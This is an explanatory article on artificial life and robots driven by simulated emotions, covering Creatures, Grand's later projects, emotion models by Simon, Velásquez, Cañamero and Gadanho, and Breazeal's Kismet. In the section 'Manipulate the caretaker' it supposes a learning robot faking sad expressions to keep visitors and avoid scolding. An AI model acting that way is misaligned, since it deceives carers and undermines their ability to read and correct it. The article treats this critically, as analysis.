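Opinions varied on whether norns were alive. Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist, called them the most impressive artificial life he had seen, but Zucconi also quotes him in 1998 describing them as "more a cunning illusion than living beings". Grand and colleagues did not claim in 1996 that norns were alive. According to a quotation on Stanford University's *Creatures* page, by 2000 Grand was happy to say they were, because they reproduced and had a metabolism.

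### The player who tormented norns

Players soon began exchanging norns through enthusiasts' websites, as *Artificial Life and the Web* (2014) records, and an add-on released in 2001 let norns travel between online worlds. *The Brain in the Machine*, a profile of Grand published by How We Get To Next, describes some players researching cures for virtual diseases, running breeding experiments and setting up adoption agencies.

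In 1998 a player who called himself AntiNorn opened a website called Tortured Norns. It showed pictures of norns he had beaten and starved, and visitors could download the animals. The journalist Mark Frauenfelder interviewed him for a Wired.com article, which The Magnet reprinted as *The Norn Torturer*. AntiNorn was in his late twenties and serving in the US Navy. He said he had wanted to see how players would react, and that the community, full of cute sites and norn romances, had grown stagnant.

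He received death threats, one of which described in detail how its author would chain him up, beat him and starve him. According to AntiNorn, most of the threats came from children aged 12 to 16. Another player organised a petition to remove his site from a ring of linked norn sites, arguing that it was emotionally abusive to children who came across it. She collected 60 signatures, but the petition failed. Other players downloaded the tortured norns, nursed them back to health and offered them for adoption.

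Grand told Salon that he had never decided whether something was wrong with AntiNorn or whether AntiNorn had a point to make. Grand also had reason to think that norns were not conscious, but they showed outward signs of suffering. A neglected norn looked miserable and recovered if someone looked after it. That was enough for many players to care, even though they could open a tool in the game and see that the misery was a list of chemical concentrations.

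### Grand's later projects

Grand thought the most important thing norns lacked was imagination. They reacted to what was around them but could not think ahead. A norn's brain records how well an action has worked in a situation but not what the action leads to, so a norn can't work out that taking the lift will bring it to food. It is also poorly equipped to learn long sequences by trial and error, because its connections stay sensitive to reward only for a while. Wilson's rules, by contrast, passed credit back from each move to the one before it.

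*Creatures* also simplified perception for the norns. When Nason asked in the interview *Steve Grand* (2007) why Grand's next creature was a physical robot, Grand replied that he had "chose[n] to cheat a lot" in *Creatures*. A norn that sees a carrot receives a signal on its food neuron, while a real animal has to find the carrot in a mass of coloured light. Grand estimated that skipping this step avoids 99.9% of the problems.

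Toby Simpson, the game's producer, told Times Higher Education that the company behind it wanted human-level intelligence in a machine by 2020. But the company soon decided to make only games and closed Grand's research division. The company shut down in 2003.

Grand went on alone, building a robot called Lucy at home that looked roughly like an orangutan. He hoped to give it the abilities of a four-month-old baby, but most of the work went into vision and movement. Lucy could follow people with its eyes, and Grand told Nason that "on a good day" it could recognise bananas. He added that a few lines of code looking for something yellow would do the same job, and that his methods almost certainly didn't match those of a mammal's brain. Igor Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London, reviewed Grand's book about the robot in *Man in the street sheds light on AI* (Times Higher Education,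 2004). He admired it as a way to explore theories of mind but thought Grand had placed some visual abilities in the wrong part of the brain. The project stopped in July 2005 for lack of money, according to the fan-run Creatures Wiki.

In 2011 Grand returned to simulated animals with Grandroids, which raised more than $50,000 from the public. He hoped to release it in 2016 but missed that date, and later renamed it Phantasia. Its animals have simulated muscles and weight, so they must learn both to want food and to walk to it.

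Their drives differ from those of norns. On the project's forum, in a reply to foggygoofball's *A brief primer on the difference between Albians and Phantasians*, Grand explained that most drives now have a comfortable middle and two uncomfortable ends. For example, a single chemical covers hunger and fullness. The animal is comfortable at a concentration of 0.5, very hungry at 1, and so full at 0 that it feels equally bad. A norn had no drive for being too full, so only the side effects of overeating could discourage it from eating too much.

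Grand has also changed what the animals learn, in an attempt to give them the foresight that norns lacked. Their brains consist of many connected maps, and each map learns how comfortable each of its states is likely to make the animal. The map then tries to reach the most comfortable state, setting goals for the maps below it if necessary. When an animal is hungry, its highest map might set the goal of eating, a lower map might set the goal of returning to where the animal last saw food, and others might set the route and the steps.

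So far the new design works less well than the old one. When Grand released the first version that members could download, he reported in Phantasia's *We're back in business!* that the animals walked into walls, became fixated on things and "still have trouble even learning to eat". He had hundreds of interacting genetic, chemical and neural settings to adjust, and often could not tell what was going wrong. Eating had been much easier for norns, which had an instinct for it and a neuron that identified food. On the Phantasia blog, Grand wrote that it is very useful to think of the brain as a system that keeps an animal from getting too hungry, cold, bored or lonely, but that this view somewhat sidesteps the question of how the brain does it.

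## Programs and robots steered by simulated emotions

A simulated emotion is an internal state, named after an emotion, that changes a system's attention, learning, action or expression. The term does not imply that the system feels anything. In *Creatures*, fear and anger worked like hunger, as chemicals that a norn learned to reduce. Other researchers used simulated emotions for different purposes, such as interrupting a machine's current activity, changing how strongly it sensed a need, or supplying the reward it learned from.

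### Emotion as an interruption

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs did not think as people do, partly because human thinking is bound up with emotion and serves many motives at once. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, agreed in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) that existing programs mostly lacked both features, and tried to show how programs could have them.

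Simon assumed that the brain does only a few things at a time and works through a hierarchy of goals. Such a system can still serve many needs by queuing them. Hunger, for example, adds the goal of finding food to the queue, and the system turns to it after finishing with the current goal. Simon therefore had the system stop working on a goal when it reached the goal, came close enough, ran out of time, or had tried several methods without success.

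A queue works only if the needs together take up a small part of the available time and each need is detected well before it becomes critical. Tyrrell's simulated animal fails the first condition, since its survival problems alone would take 109% of its time. Some threats also require an immediate response. Simon therefore added an interrupt system, which monitors for anything urgent while the main program runs and can suspend that program when necessary. The trigger could be a loud noise, a bodily reserve running low, or a memory that causes anxiety. For bodily needs, each drive grows with the hours of deprivation and interrupts the program once it passes a threshold.

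Simon identified this interrupt system with much of what people call emotion. Sudden, intense stimuli interrupt what a person is doing, arouse the body and produce feelings, and his theory mainly concerns the interruption. The theory predicts that emotion fades as a situation becomes familiar. For example, a beginner on a bicycle keeps interrupting a conversation to attend to the road, while a practised rider does both with little agitation. The theory also explains how emotion can do harm. A persistent stimulus can keep interrupting the response it set off, so that the person never manages an organised response.

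Simon's argument is a good one for interrupts, but whether it supports anything else is less clear. Bryson's Edmund checked for predators at every step and dropped whatever it was doing when it found one, which meets Simon's requirements without simulating fear.

In *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), the philosopher Aaron Sloman and his colleague Monica Croucher described emotions as complex processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. For example, when something violates one motive, or a person imagines that it does, the effects can disturb the processes that serve other motives. They argued that understanding emotions requires studying the architecture of the whole mind.

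In *Emotions*, a post to an online discussion group, Sloman (1990) argued that an agent with limited resources, many changing motives and an unpredictable world needs mechanisms that "INCIDENTALLY are capable of generating emotional states". *Analysis of a model of emotions* lists Sloman and Croucher among theorists who hold a stronger view, that such a machine would have to be emotional in order to survive. In the 1990 post, Sloman claimed only that the useful mechanisms can produce emotion, which is compatible with the emotion itself being useless or harmful.

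Simon's and Sloman's accounts suggest different ways to build a robot. In Simon's account, emotion is useful, so a designer has a reason to build it in. In Sloman's, emotions arise as a side effect when a designer gets the handling of motives right, so adding a separate component called "fear" may be misguided. Most of the engineers who took up the subject in the 1990s built separate components for emotions.

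### From a goal to anger to an action

Programmers turned to appraisal theory to determine which emotion a machine should have, since an interrupt system doesn't do this. In appraisal theory, an emotion results from evaluating an event against one's goals or needs, and different evaluations produce different emotions. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) gives the example of anger, which comes from judging that a situation harms one's goals, that somebody is responsible, and that one has at least some power over what happens.

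Programmers most often used the theory of emotion that Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins presented in their 1988 book *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*. It sorted 22 types of emotion by what a person is evaluating. People judge events by their goals, actions by their standards, and objects by their tastes. An event that helps a goal brings joy, and one that harms it brings distress. A blameworthy action brings reproach. Anger combines distress at an event with reproach for whoever caused it. Programmers could easily turn these distinctions into if-then rules. Clark Elliott's Affective Reasoner, a 1992 doctoral project at Northwestern University, applied such rules to a group of interacting characters.

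Suppose a courier in a game has a parcel to deliver, and another character hides it. The rules and numbers below are invented, but they follow the theory's structure.

| Step | What the program computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Importance of delivering the parcel | 0.8 |
| Event | Chance of delivery falls from 0.9 to 0.4 | Loss of 0.5 |
| Distress | Importance × loss | 0.4 |
| Reproach | How wrong the courier considers hiding a parcel | 0.6 |
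| Anger | Average of distress and reproach, minus a threshold of 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Action | Anger is above zero and the culprit is no stronger than the courier | Demand the parcel back |

If the wind had blown the parcel away, the program would compute the same distress but no anger, because there would be nobody to blame, and the courier would go and look for the parcel. If the culprit were much stronger, the courier might complain to a third character instead.

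With rules like these, an author can make characters react differently to the same event and can always find out why a character became angry. But the author also has to supply the importance of the goal, the standards and the threshold. Moerland and colleagues note that appraisal theories describe the structure of emotions well but do not easily explain where the appraisals come from or what emotion does for intelligence. An author can create a believable character without answering these questions, but a robot that must keep itself running is a harder test of whether emotions are useful.

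### Velásquez's robots

Juan Velásquez began working on simulated emotions at MIT, where Maes and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky advised his master's work. His design, Cathexis, gave a pet robot called Yuppy six simulated emotions: anger, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and disgust. Moerland and colleagues count Cathexis among the earliest models of emotion in this kind of architecture and note that it later formed the basis for the social robot Kismet.

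In the version that Velásquez published in 1997, the program recomputes the intensity of every emotion at each step. In simplified form,

$$I_t = \text{limit}\,\bigl[\text{decay}(I_{t-1}) + L + G - H\bigr]$$

Here *I* is the intensity of one emotion and *L* is the total input from its elicitors, the events and internal conditions that provoke it. *G* is the support from related emotions, *H* is the inhibition from opposed ones, and the limit keeps the result between zero and a maximum. An emotion affects behaviour only while its intensity is above a threshold.

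As an invented example, suppose a robot's fear starts at 20, loses a tenth of its intensity at each step, and has a threshold of 40. The robot's happiness subtracts another 10 at each step. A loud noise adds 50, so fear rises to 18 + 50 − 10 = 58 and becomes active. At the next step the noise has stopped, but fear is still 52.2 − 10 = 42.2, so it stays active. One step later it drops to about 28 and no longer has an effect. The fear outlasts the noise, but it would fade sooner in a happier robot.

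Active emotions then compete with drives and perceptions to influence what the robot does. Each behaviour adds up the signals in its favour, and the robot performs the behaviour with the highest total. For example, fear might add its 58 units to the total for backing away and so outweigh a drive that favours approaching a person.

Velásquez's doctoral thesis, *When Robots Weep* (2007), gives emotions a larger role. It treats each emotion as an "affect program", a separate mode of operation that the robot enters when it meets a certain kind of situation. Each mode changes perception, attention, motivation, learning and movement together. The fear program, for instance, can produce flight, fright or fight. Velásquez used these programs on Yuppy, on Coco, a mobile robot shaped like a baby gorilla, and on a simulated robot called Marvin.

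Yuppy also underwent a form of conditioning, in which an event acquires an emotional effect by occurring together with another event that already has it. A dog that has been hit with a stick, for example, comes to fear the sight of one. Other experiments examined habituation, in which a robot's response to a repeated stimulus weakens, and how cues linked to rewards attract attention.

Velásquez presented these experiments as demonstrations of what the framework could do. They are good evidence that one design can produce several effects known from animal psychology, some of them on a physical robot, but they include no score showing that Yuppy's fear worked better than a simpler design, such as a rule to back away from loud noises and from anything that had recently preceded one.

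### Cañamero's creatures and their hormones

Lola Cañamero's first system, from 1997, was a simulated two-dimensional world called Gridland. Its creatures had to find consumable resources, get around obstacles and survive attacks by hostile agents. Cañamero (2019) explains in *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research* that she based their emotions on the psychologist Nico Frijda's view that each emotion changes an agent's relation to its surroundings. Anger blocks outside influences, fear protects the agent from them, and sadness stops or delays activity that the agent isn't ready for.

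Each creature had a simulated body with several variables to keep within safe ranges. Emotions acted on this body through simulated hormones, some with general effects and others affecting only particular receptors. Emotions normally helped the creature keep its variables within these ranges, but an excessive emotion did damage. A very angry creature could bump into things and hurt itself. Its anger could also disturb the neural network that recognised objects, making the creature interact with the wrong object.

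Cañamero's account describes how the emotions work but does not compare survival with and without them. She also acknowledges that the model's complexity makes it hard to trace a creature's behaviour to particular mechanisms. Her later work with Orlando Avila-García is simpler and more informative. In *Hormonal Modulation of Perception in Motivation-Based Action Selection Architectures* (2005), they used small Lego robots in an arena one metre square, where bright patches on the floor represented heat and dark patches represented food. Each robot had to keep its temperature and energy above zero, but warming up used energy and feeding lowered its temperature.

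The strength of each motivation was

$$m = d + \alpha\,d\,c$$

where *d* is the deficit and *c* is the strength of the cue, such as food within reach. Apart from the weight α, this has the same form as the expression that Tyrrell used for thirst. The strongest motivation determined the behaviour.

The design kept a single robot alive in an arena of its own, but with two robots in the arena it broke down. A robot might stay too long at one resource while its other need became critical, or its rival might push it off the patch. The remedy was a hormone whose concentration *g* rose both with the robot's risk of death and with the sight of the rival. The hormone reduced the attention that the robot paid to food and heat nearby:

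$$\alpha = \max(1-g,\,0)$$

(The published equation uses the minimum function here, evidently by mistake.) Suppose a robot has a temperature deficit of 0.9 and an energy deficit of 0.6, and is standing at food with a cue strength of 0.9. With α at 1, its motivation to eat is 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14, so it keeps eating despite its larger temperature deficit. If the hormone level reaches 0.9, α falls to 0.1, the motivation to eat drops to about 0.65, and the robot leaves to find heat.

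The same hormone could switch off the robot's bumpers when the rival was in front of it. A robot in no danger of dying then pushed the rival away, while one at risk backed off. Avila-García and Cañamero wrote that an observer might interpret this as aggression and fear, though the program had no component for either.

They ran 16 trials of about five minutes each, with the same architecture minus the hormone as the control. They reported that the version with the hormone did better, making the robots' cycles of feeding and warming stable and viable again. They published the measurements in a separate paper in 2004.

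A second set-up shows more directly how a hormone can alter a perceived need. The robot now had a third variable, called integrity, which fell whenever a predator robot rammed it and which it could restore at a nest. Its sensor pointed forwards, so it seldom saw the predator, and in preliminary trials it paid too little attention to damage even when the predator was in sight. Each sighting therefore released a hormone that decayed by 2% per step, up to a maximum concentration of 100. The robot sensed its damage as

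$$d_{\text{perceived}} = \min(d + 0.005\,g,\;1)$$

Suppose a robot has an integrity deficit of 0.2, an energy deficit of 0.5 and no cues in sight. Without the hormone, it looks for food. Just after a close encounter, with the hormone at 100, its perceived damage is 0.7 and it heads for the nest. If nothing else changes, the hormone concentration falls below 60 after 26 steps, perceived damage drops below 0.5, and the robot goes back to looking for food.

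The hormone is a sensible solution to a real problem, but it works as a fading memory of the predator. An ordinary timer that raised the priority of repair for some seconds after each sighting might do about as well, and it would be a better comparison than a robot with no memory of the predator.

### Gadanho and Hallam's learning robot

Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam, at the University of Edinburgh, came closest to a proper test of what emotions contribute. Their simulated robot learned by trial and error when to use a few ready-made behaviours. In grid worlds like Wilson's, each move is an obvious point at which to learn and choose again, but a robot that moves continuously has no such points. If it switches behaviours too often, none of them has time to work, and if it waits too long, it may stay stuck against a wall.

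*Emotion-triggered Learning in Autonomous Robot Control* (Gadanho and Hallam, 1999) describes a robot with simulated fear, anger, happiness and sadness. These emotions depended on the robot's sensations and in turn influenced them through a set of simulated hormones. The emotional state supplied the reward, so the robot learned to choose behaviours that led to pleasant states. A significant change in that state also triggered the robot to evaluate its last behaviour and choose another, much as Simon had proposed. The paper reports that this trigger made learning more efficient than traditional approaches did. In an early experiment on a simple foraging-like task, however, emotions did not work when the robot used them directly as its reward.

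Gadanho (2003), in *Learning Behavior-Selection by Emotions and Cognition in a Multi-Goal Robot Task*, used a simulated Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, in a maze with two lights that marked energy sources. The robot could avoid obstacles, seek light or follow walls, but none of these behaviours was fully reliable. Although it normally had to avoid collisions, it had to bump into a source to recharge. It then had to turn its back to the light quickly, because it took in energy through its rear sensors and only for a short time. Each source ran out after a few uses, so the robot had to travel between them.

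In this study Gadanho replaced the emotion model with three homeostatic variables. These stood for energy, freedom from collisions, and activity, with weights of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. Each had a range of values that counted as its target. The reward, which Gadanho called well-being, was

$$\phi = 0.6\,r + \sum_h c_h w_h + 0.2\sum_h p_h w_h$$

The term *r* describes the robot's present condition. It is 1 if every variable is on target or improving, and otherwise it is the negative of the largest weighted deviation. For each variable *h* with weight *w<sub>h</sub>*, *c<sub>h</sub>* is positive for a change for the better, such as +1 for a return to target, and negative for a change for the worse. The last term scores predicted changes in the same way.

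Suppose the robot's energy is at 0.45 and falling, halfway between empty and the edge of its best range, and the other variables are on target. Then *r* is −0.5 and well-being is −0.3. If the robot bumps into a source and senses available energy at a strength of 0.8, the prediction adds 0.16 and well-being becomes −0.14. When energy returns to its target, well-being jumps to 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 for that step. Both the prediction and the return to target also make the robot choose a behaviour again.

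Gadanho tested each controller in 100 trials of three million steps. The table shows averages over the last 500,000 steps, with energy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Controller | Energy | Steps in collision | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion model | 0.54 | 2.14% | 1.98 |
| Homeostatic variables | 0.61 | 1.21% | 1.68 |
| Homeostatic variables and learned rules | 0.69 | 0.74% | 1.78 |
| The same, choosing at fixed intervals | 0.09 | 4.36% | 0.78 |
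| The same, choosing at events, no learning | 0.25 | 1.20% | 1.84 |
| Random choice at fixed intervals | 0.02 | 3.74% | 0.83 |

The emotion model did not beat the simpler design. The robot with homeostatic variables did somewhat better on energy and collisions, though the robot with emotions covered more ground. Gadanho and Hallam had built the emotion model for this task, so it was at no disadvantage, except that the new version of the task was slightly harder. Gadanho reports that the emotion model had beaten more traditional methods in earlier experiments.

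The timing of choices mattered far more. The robot that learned but chose at fixed intervals kept only 0.09 of its energy on average, while a robot that learned nothing but chose again whenever a variable changed state or a change seemed likely kept 0.25. Gadanho also removed parts of the homeostatic design one at a time. Without predictions in the reward, average energy was almost unchanged at 0.62. When predictions no longer prompted the robot to choose again, average energy fell to zero.

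This result supports Simon's idea fairly well, since the robot needed a way to notice events and interrupt what it was doing. But the events were changes in conditions such as light or available energy, and the designer had decided in advance which of them counted as progress. Choosing again at fixed intervals is also a weak baseline. A more informative comparison would be with a controller that chose again whenever its sensor readings changed markedly, and had no emotions or homeostatic variables.

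Emotions may still be useful as a reward in other tasks. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014) found that learning agents with rewards modelled on emotion outperformed standard goal-oriented agents, particularly when the agents could perceive little of their surroundings. They used emotion differently from Gadanho and Hallam, and their result suggests that the benefit depends on what information the standard reward leaves out.

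### Control variables with emotional names

An obvious objection to all these systems is that their emotions are ordinary control variables with names that make them sound like more. Fear in Velásquez's system is a number that rises with certain inputs and then decays. The hormone in the Lego robots is a fading memory. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had made the general complaint in 1976, when he criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "understand" and then crediting the programs with understanding. He suggested that they try a meaningless label and see whether anyone could still tell what the part did.

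Gadanho's study makes the objection hard to dismiss, because what she called the emotion system would have performed the same under any other name. She had replaced the emotion model with homeostatic variables and wrote that the new version "does not model emotions explicitly". Yet when she combined it with the rule learner, she called it the emotion system and the rule learner the cognitive system. She chose the first name because the emotion system's reward resembled a feeling of well-being and because it learned vague, general associations.

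Sloman could accept much of this, because he saw an emotion as a state of a whole architecture, not a variable. An architecture can enter such a state when it has many motives and too few resources to deal with them. He also distinguished having an emotion from feeling one, which requires additional mechanisms for self-monitoring. The full human range, including nausea and being startled, would need a humanlike body or a simulation of its feedback. But he thought that a nearly disembodied intelligence with the right architecture could be excited at the prospect of a deep mathematical discovery and disappointed if the attempt failed. On this view, machines can have emotions in principle, but most of the machines people had built did not.

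Cañamero defends the word "emotion" by pointing to what the mechanisms do. Following Frijda, she lists four functions of emotion: to signal that an event matters to the system's concerns, to detect difficulties in dealing with it, to reset priorities and resources in response, and to do this for all concerns in parallel. From a functional point of view, a system whose mechanisms perform some of these functions partly has emotions. By this standard, a robot that gives repair a higher priority after detecting a predator partly has fear, however its program is built.

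The standard is clear enough to apply, but many things meet it. Edmund's check for predators performs some of the functions too, and so does an alarm system that diverts power to its pumps when it detects a flood. Cañamero warns against defining emotion by a list of features and then calling anything with those features an emotion. She also asks what justifies calling part of a program an "amygdala", after a brain region involved in fear, and how misleading such names can be.

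## Kismet: a robot whose drives are satisfied by people

In the late 1990s Cynthia Breazeal, a doctoral student of Rodney Brooks at MIT, built Kismet, a robot that could meet most of its needs only if a person helped. By contrast, Gadanho's robot recharged at lights, and Cañamero's Lego robots looked for patches of heat and food. Kismet was a head on a platform, about one and a half times the size of a human head, with cameras, microphones, and movable eyebrows, eyelids, ears and lips. It had no arms and could not travel, so when it needed a toy, someone had to bring one.

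Breazeal modeled Kismet on a baby cared for by a parent. A baby can do little for itself, but its facial expressions and cries prompt the parent to feed it, play with it or leave it alone. The parent also adjusts the play to keep the baby from being bored or overwhelmed, which helps the baby learn. Breazeal wanted people to do the same for a robot. Much of Kismet's emotion system resembled Velásquez's, but in his system emotions mainly selected the robot's actions, while Kismet's also had to show a person what was wrong.

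### Drives with two bad ends

Each of Kismet's main drives could become too high or too low, like the drives that Grand later gave the animals in Phantasia. Breazeal describes the first version of Kismet, from 1998, in *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions*. A drive's level rises when the robot gets no stimulation and falls when it gets the right stimulus. The robot is understimulated at high positive values, overwhelmed at large negative values, and balanced in between. A stimulus that is too intense pushes the level below the balanced range.

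The 1998 design had four drives:

| Drive | Understimulated | Overwhelmed | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Lonely | Asocial | Face-to-face play with a person |
| Stimulation | Bored | Confused | Playing with toys or with its own voice |
| Security | Everything is predictable | Insecure | Events that the robot did not expect |
| Fatigue | Exhausted | None described | Sleep, which also resets the other drives |

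By 1999 Kismet had only three drives, which Breazeal lists in *Robot in Society* as social, stimulation and fatigue. The security drive was probably dropped because it depended on the robot learning to predict the effects of its actions, and Kismet did not yet learn.

### From a drive to a face

*Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) explains how Kismet's drives affect its facial expression. The program assigns three numbers, each between −1,250 and 1,250, to everything that matters to the robot. Arousal is how stirring the thing is, valence is how pleasant it is, and stance is whether the robot should approach or withdraw. A balanced drive contributes pleasant valence and medium arousal. An understimulated drive contributes unpleasant valence and low arousal, which lead to boredom and then sorrow. An overwhelmed drive contributes unpleasant valence and high arousal, which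 lead to distress. Praise, scolding, sudden movements and the success or failure of the robot's current behaviour also contribute numbers.

At first, Breazeal averaged all these contributions, and the robot sometimes failed to react to danger. A threatening toy has an arousal of 1,200. If a tired robot's fatigue drive contributes −1,000 (an invented figure), the average is only 100, so the robot stays calm when it should protect itself. In the later version, each emotion averages only the contributions that fit its own profile, so fear ignores the low arousal that comes from fatigue. The activation of an emotion is then

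$$A = E + B + P - \delta_t$$

Here *E* is how well the contributions fit the emotion, and *B* is a fixed bias that makes some emotions easier to trigger than others. *P* is a bonus for the emotion already active, which keeps the robot from switching back and forth, and *δ<sub>t</sub>* makes the emotion fade within seconds. Nine processes compete, including joy, anger, fear, sorrow and interest. Only the winner becomes active, and its three numbers determine how the program blends nine basic facial postures into one expression.

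Two other features make the face easier to read. In the 1999 design, only the drive the robot is currently trying to satisfy can affect its expression, so a robot that is both lonely and tired does not show a mixture. Each emotion also has a lower threshold for changing the face than for changing behaviour. If someone shakes a toy too close to Kismet, the robot looks frightened before it tries to escape, which gives the person time to stop.

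### From loneliness to withdrawal

Two recorded runs show most of a cycle. In one, a run of about 130 seconds that Breazeal published in 1999, Kismet began with nobody in view, a high social drive and a sad face. The drive activated a behaviour that moved the robot's eyes to search for a person. After about ten seconds the cameras detected a face, and Kismet wiggled its ears in greeting and began to play. The person moved out of view at 28 seconds, and the robot soon looked sad again and resumed its search. The person came back at 42 seconds and play continued.

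The second run shows overload. It comes from Breazeal's doctoral thesis and involves a toy and the stimulation drive, but the social drive works the same way when a person moves too much or comes too close. Breazeal (2000), in *Sociable Machines*, gives the following sequence:

| Time | What the person does | Stimulation drive | Kismet's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 s | Nothing | Understimulated | Sad |
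| 5–45 s | Waves a toy gently | Falls into the balanced range and stays there | Interested |
| 45–70 s | Makes large, sweeping movements | Moves towards the overwhelmed end | Increasingly afraid |
| About 75 s | Stops | Begins to recover | Fear peaks, then fades |
| Until 105 s | Waves gently again | Balanced | Interested |
| After 105 s | Stops for good | Understimulated again | Sad |

The experimenter stopped just before the escape response. If the sweeping had continued, fear would have passed its second threshold, and Kismet would have closed its eyes and turned its head away. Kismet would then have had nothing to look at, so the drive would have risen through the balanced range until the robot was searching again.

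In another run a person kept playing with Kismet when it was tired. Play blocked the sleep behaviour, so the fatigue drive kept rising, and the robot looked frustrated and then angry. When fatigue neared its maximum, Kismet went to sleep anyway. Breazeal expected people to see the robot as a cranky, overtired child and leave it alone.

### How well people read the robot

In the earliest experiments, in 1998, a person moved sliders on a screen to tell the program what Kismet was supposed to be seeing, because the robot's cameras did not yet supply its perceptions. Breazeal could show that the drives, emotions and expressions interacted as intended, but not that the robot could perceive anyone. The runs in the thesis did use the cameras, but the person waving the toy was an experimenter who knew when to stop waving it.

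Later studies brought in other people. *Regulation and Entrainment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Breazeal, 2002) reports a study of tone of voice. A program used the pitch and energy of speech, but not the words, to classify it as praise, scolding, comfort, a call for attention or neutral speech. It classified 81.9% of 371 new recordings correctly, including nearly all the scoldings. Five women, who spoke five languages between them and one of whom already knew the robot well, then tried to praise, scold, comfort and alert Kismet, and signalled when they thought it had understood.

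All five women used Kismet's expression to judge whether they had succeeded, and repeated themselves until they saw the expression they wanted. When one praised Kismet and it looked sad, she tried again in a higher, more excited voice until it smiled. When the women scolded the robot and it lowered its head and looked sad, several felt "terrible" or "guilty", and they often stopped at once.

In the turn-taking study, four people aged 12 to 28 who were new to Kismet held pretend conversations with it while it babbled. The robot needed at least half a second of silence before it could reply, about twice as long as an adult needs. It looked aside to keep its turn, and raised its eyebrows or leaned forward to give it up. On average, 82.5% of turns went smoothly. The participants began to use shorter phrases and wait longer, and the stretches without interruptions or awkward pauses tended to get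 longer. For one participant, the first such stretch lasted 13 seconds and a later one 70 seconds.

Breazeal attributed this to people following the robot's cues. That is plausible, but she did not compare Kismet with a robot that paused for just as long and kept its face still, so people may simply have learned to wait.

The 2003 paper reports two direct tests of Kismet's expressions. In one, seventeen people, most of them 12-year-olds, matched pictures of Kismet to one of ten labels, so guessing would have been right 10% of the time. In the other, seven different people watched videos and chose from seven labels, so guessing would have been right 14% of the time.

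| Expression | Correct, still picture | Correct, video |
|---|---|---|
| Sorrow | 83% | 86% |
| Joy | 82% | 57% |
| Surprise | 82% | 71% |
| Anger | 77% | 86% |
| Disgust | 71% | 86% |
| Stern | 54% | Not tested |
| Fear | 47% | 86% |
| Interest | Not tested | 71% |
| Average | 70.9% | 77.6% |

People clearly did much better than chance. Breazeal also suggested that movement makes the expressions easier to recognise, but the evidence for this is weak. On the six expressions that appeared in both tests, the video group averaged about 79% and the other group about 74%, a difference of roughly two of the video group's 42 answers. The video group also had fewer labels to choose from.

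Together, these studies are good evidence that people can read Kismet's face and change what they do in response, even though the groups were tiny. Breazeal's larger aim was for Kismet to learn from people, and she needed this result first.

### The learning that did not follow

In 1998 Breazeal left the details of learning to future papers, and the following year she described three learning mechanisms as work in progress. A carer's praise would put Kismet into a pleasant state and strengthen whatever it had just done, while scolding would have the opposite effect. In her thesis, she proposed that the drives should eventually supply a reward. If Kismet made a certain sound and somebody happened to bring a toy, the stimulation drive would fall, and the robot would become more likely to make that sound when it was bored. After many such exchanges, the sound might work as a request for a toy.

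Norns had learned from falling drives since 1996, but Kismet would have had to learn this way from people, who are much less predictable than simulated food. Breazeal also had to tune many of Kismet's settings by hand, and she acknowledged that designers of systems this complex introduced learning only in limited ways, if at all. In 2003 she still listed learning from social exchanges as an important next step. By then she had finished her doctorate and left the laboratory, which owned Kismet and kept it.

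Kismet drew people into the kind of play from which infants learn. The project did not show that a robot could learn from that play, so it offers no evidence about what a machine would learn from having social drives.

### "Manipulate the caretaker"

According to the 1998 paper, Kismet would use the skills it acquired in social exchanges to "manipulate the caretaker such that its drives are satisfied". In 1999 Breazeal wrote more mildly of a robot that could "socially influence" its carer. The idea came from research on infants, who gradually learn which cry brings which response. Their influence is usually harmless, because parents generally want to meet their needs anyway. Some of Kismet's influence was just as harmless. For example, when a person came too close, the robot's reaction could prompt them to move back to a distance at which its cameras worked better.

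The problem is that Kismet's social drive falls when a face is in view and moving at the right intensity, even if the person wants to leave. A robot with such a drive can satisfy it by being good company, but also by making people feel bad about leaving. Breazeal chose some of Kismet's expressions for their effect on people. In her list of emotional responses, sorrow is meant to evoke sympathy and attention, and anger is meant to get the carer to behave differently.

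Kismet could not exploit this, because it did not learn and its expressions were tied to its internal state. It looked sad only if its program had activated sorrow. The learning that Breazeal proposed could have weakened this tie. Suppose visitors stay for one minute when a robot smiles and three minutes when it looks sad. If the robot can control its expression and receives a reward whenever its social drive falls, it will learn to look sad as soon as visitors arrive. Carers would then learn less about its state from its face, which was useful to them only because it showed that state.

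The overwhelmed range gives some protection, because a robot whose social drive has a balanced middle stops seeking company once it has had enough, while one that always gains from more attention does not. But the range doesn't restrict how the robot gets company.

Breazeal's other proposal was that a robot could learn from praise and scolding, which she described as a possible simple form of empathy. This seems to offer a better safeguard, since a carer could scold a robot for making visitors feel guilty, but the robot can influence the scolding too. In the voice study, several women stopped scolding Kismet, or apologised, when it looked sad. A robot that learned to avoid scolding could learn to look sad early, without changing the behaviour that had annoyed its carer.

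### Turkle's objection

Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist and ethnographer at MIT, was troubled by how well such robots worked on people. In the summer of 2001, she, Breazeal and Brian Scassellati, the chief developer of a humanoid robot called Cog, introduced Kismet and Cog to 60 children, some as young as five. Most children had about 20 minutes alone with one robot. Their paper with colleagues, *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, describes the work as exploratory, not as an experiment.

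Many children treated Kismet as a baby. They sang to it, hugged it and showed it toys, and one made it a birthday cake out of clay. Many believed they had taught it something. When Kismet broke down, as it often did, they said it was deaf, asleep, shy or speaking another language. Others got angry, and two boys pushed objects into its mouth. Jonathan, who was eight, decided that Kismet had stopped talking to him because it liked his brothers better. IEET's *The Turkle Test* recounts a similar case from Turkle's book *Alone Together*, in which a 12-year-old girl took a malfunction as a sign that Kismet disliked her, and she became sullen. The researchers held an emergency meeting on the ethics of exposing children to a robot whose faults could look like indifference.

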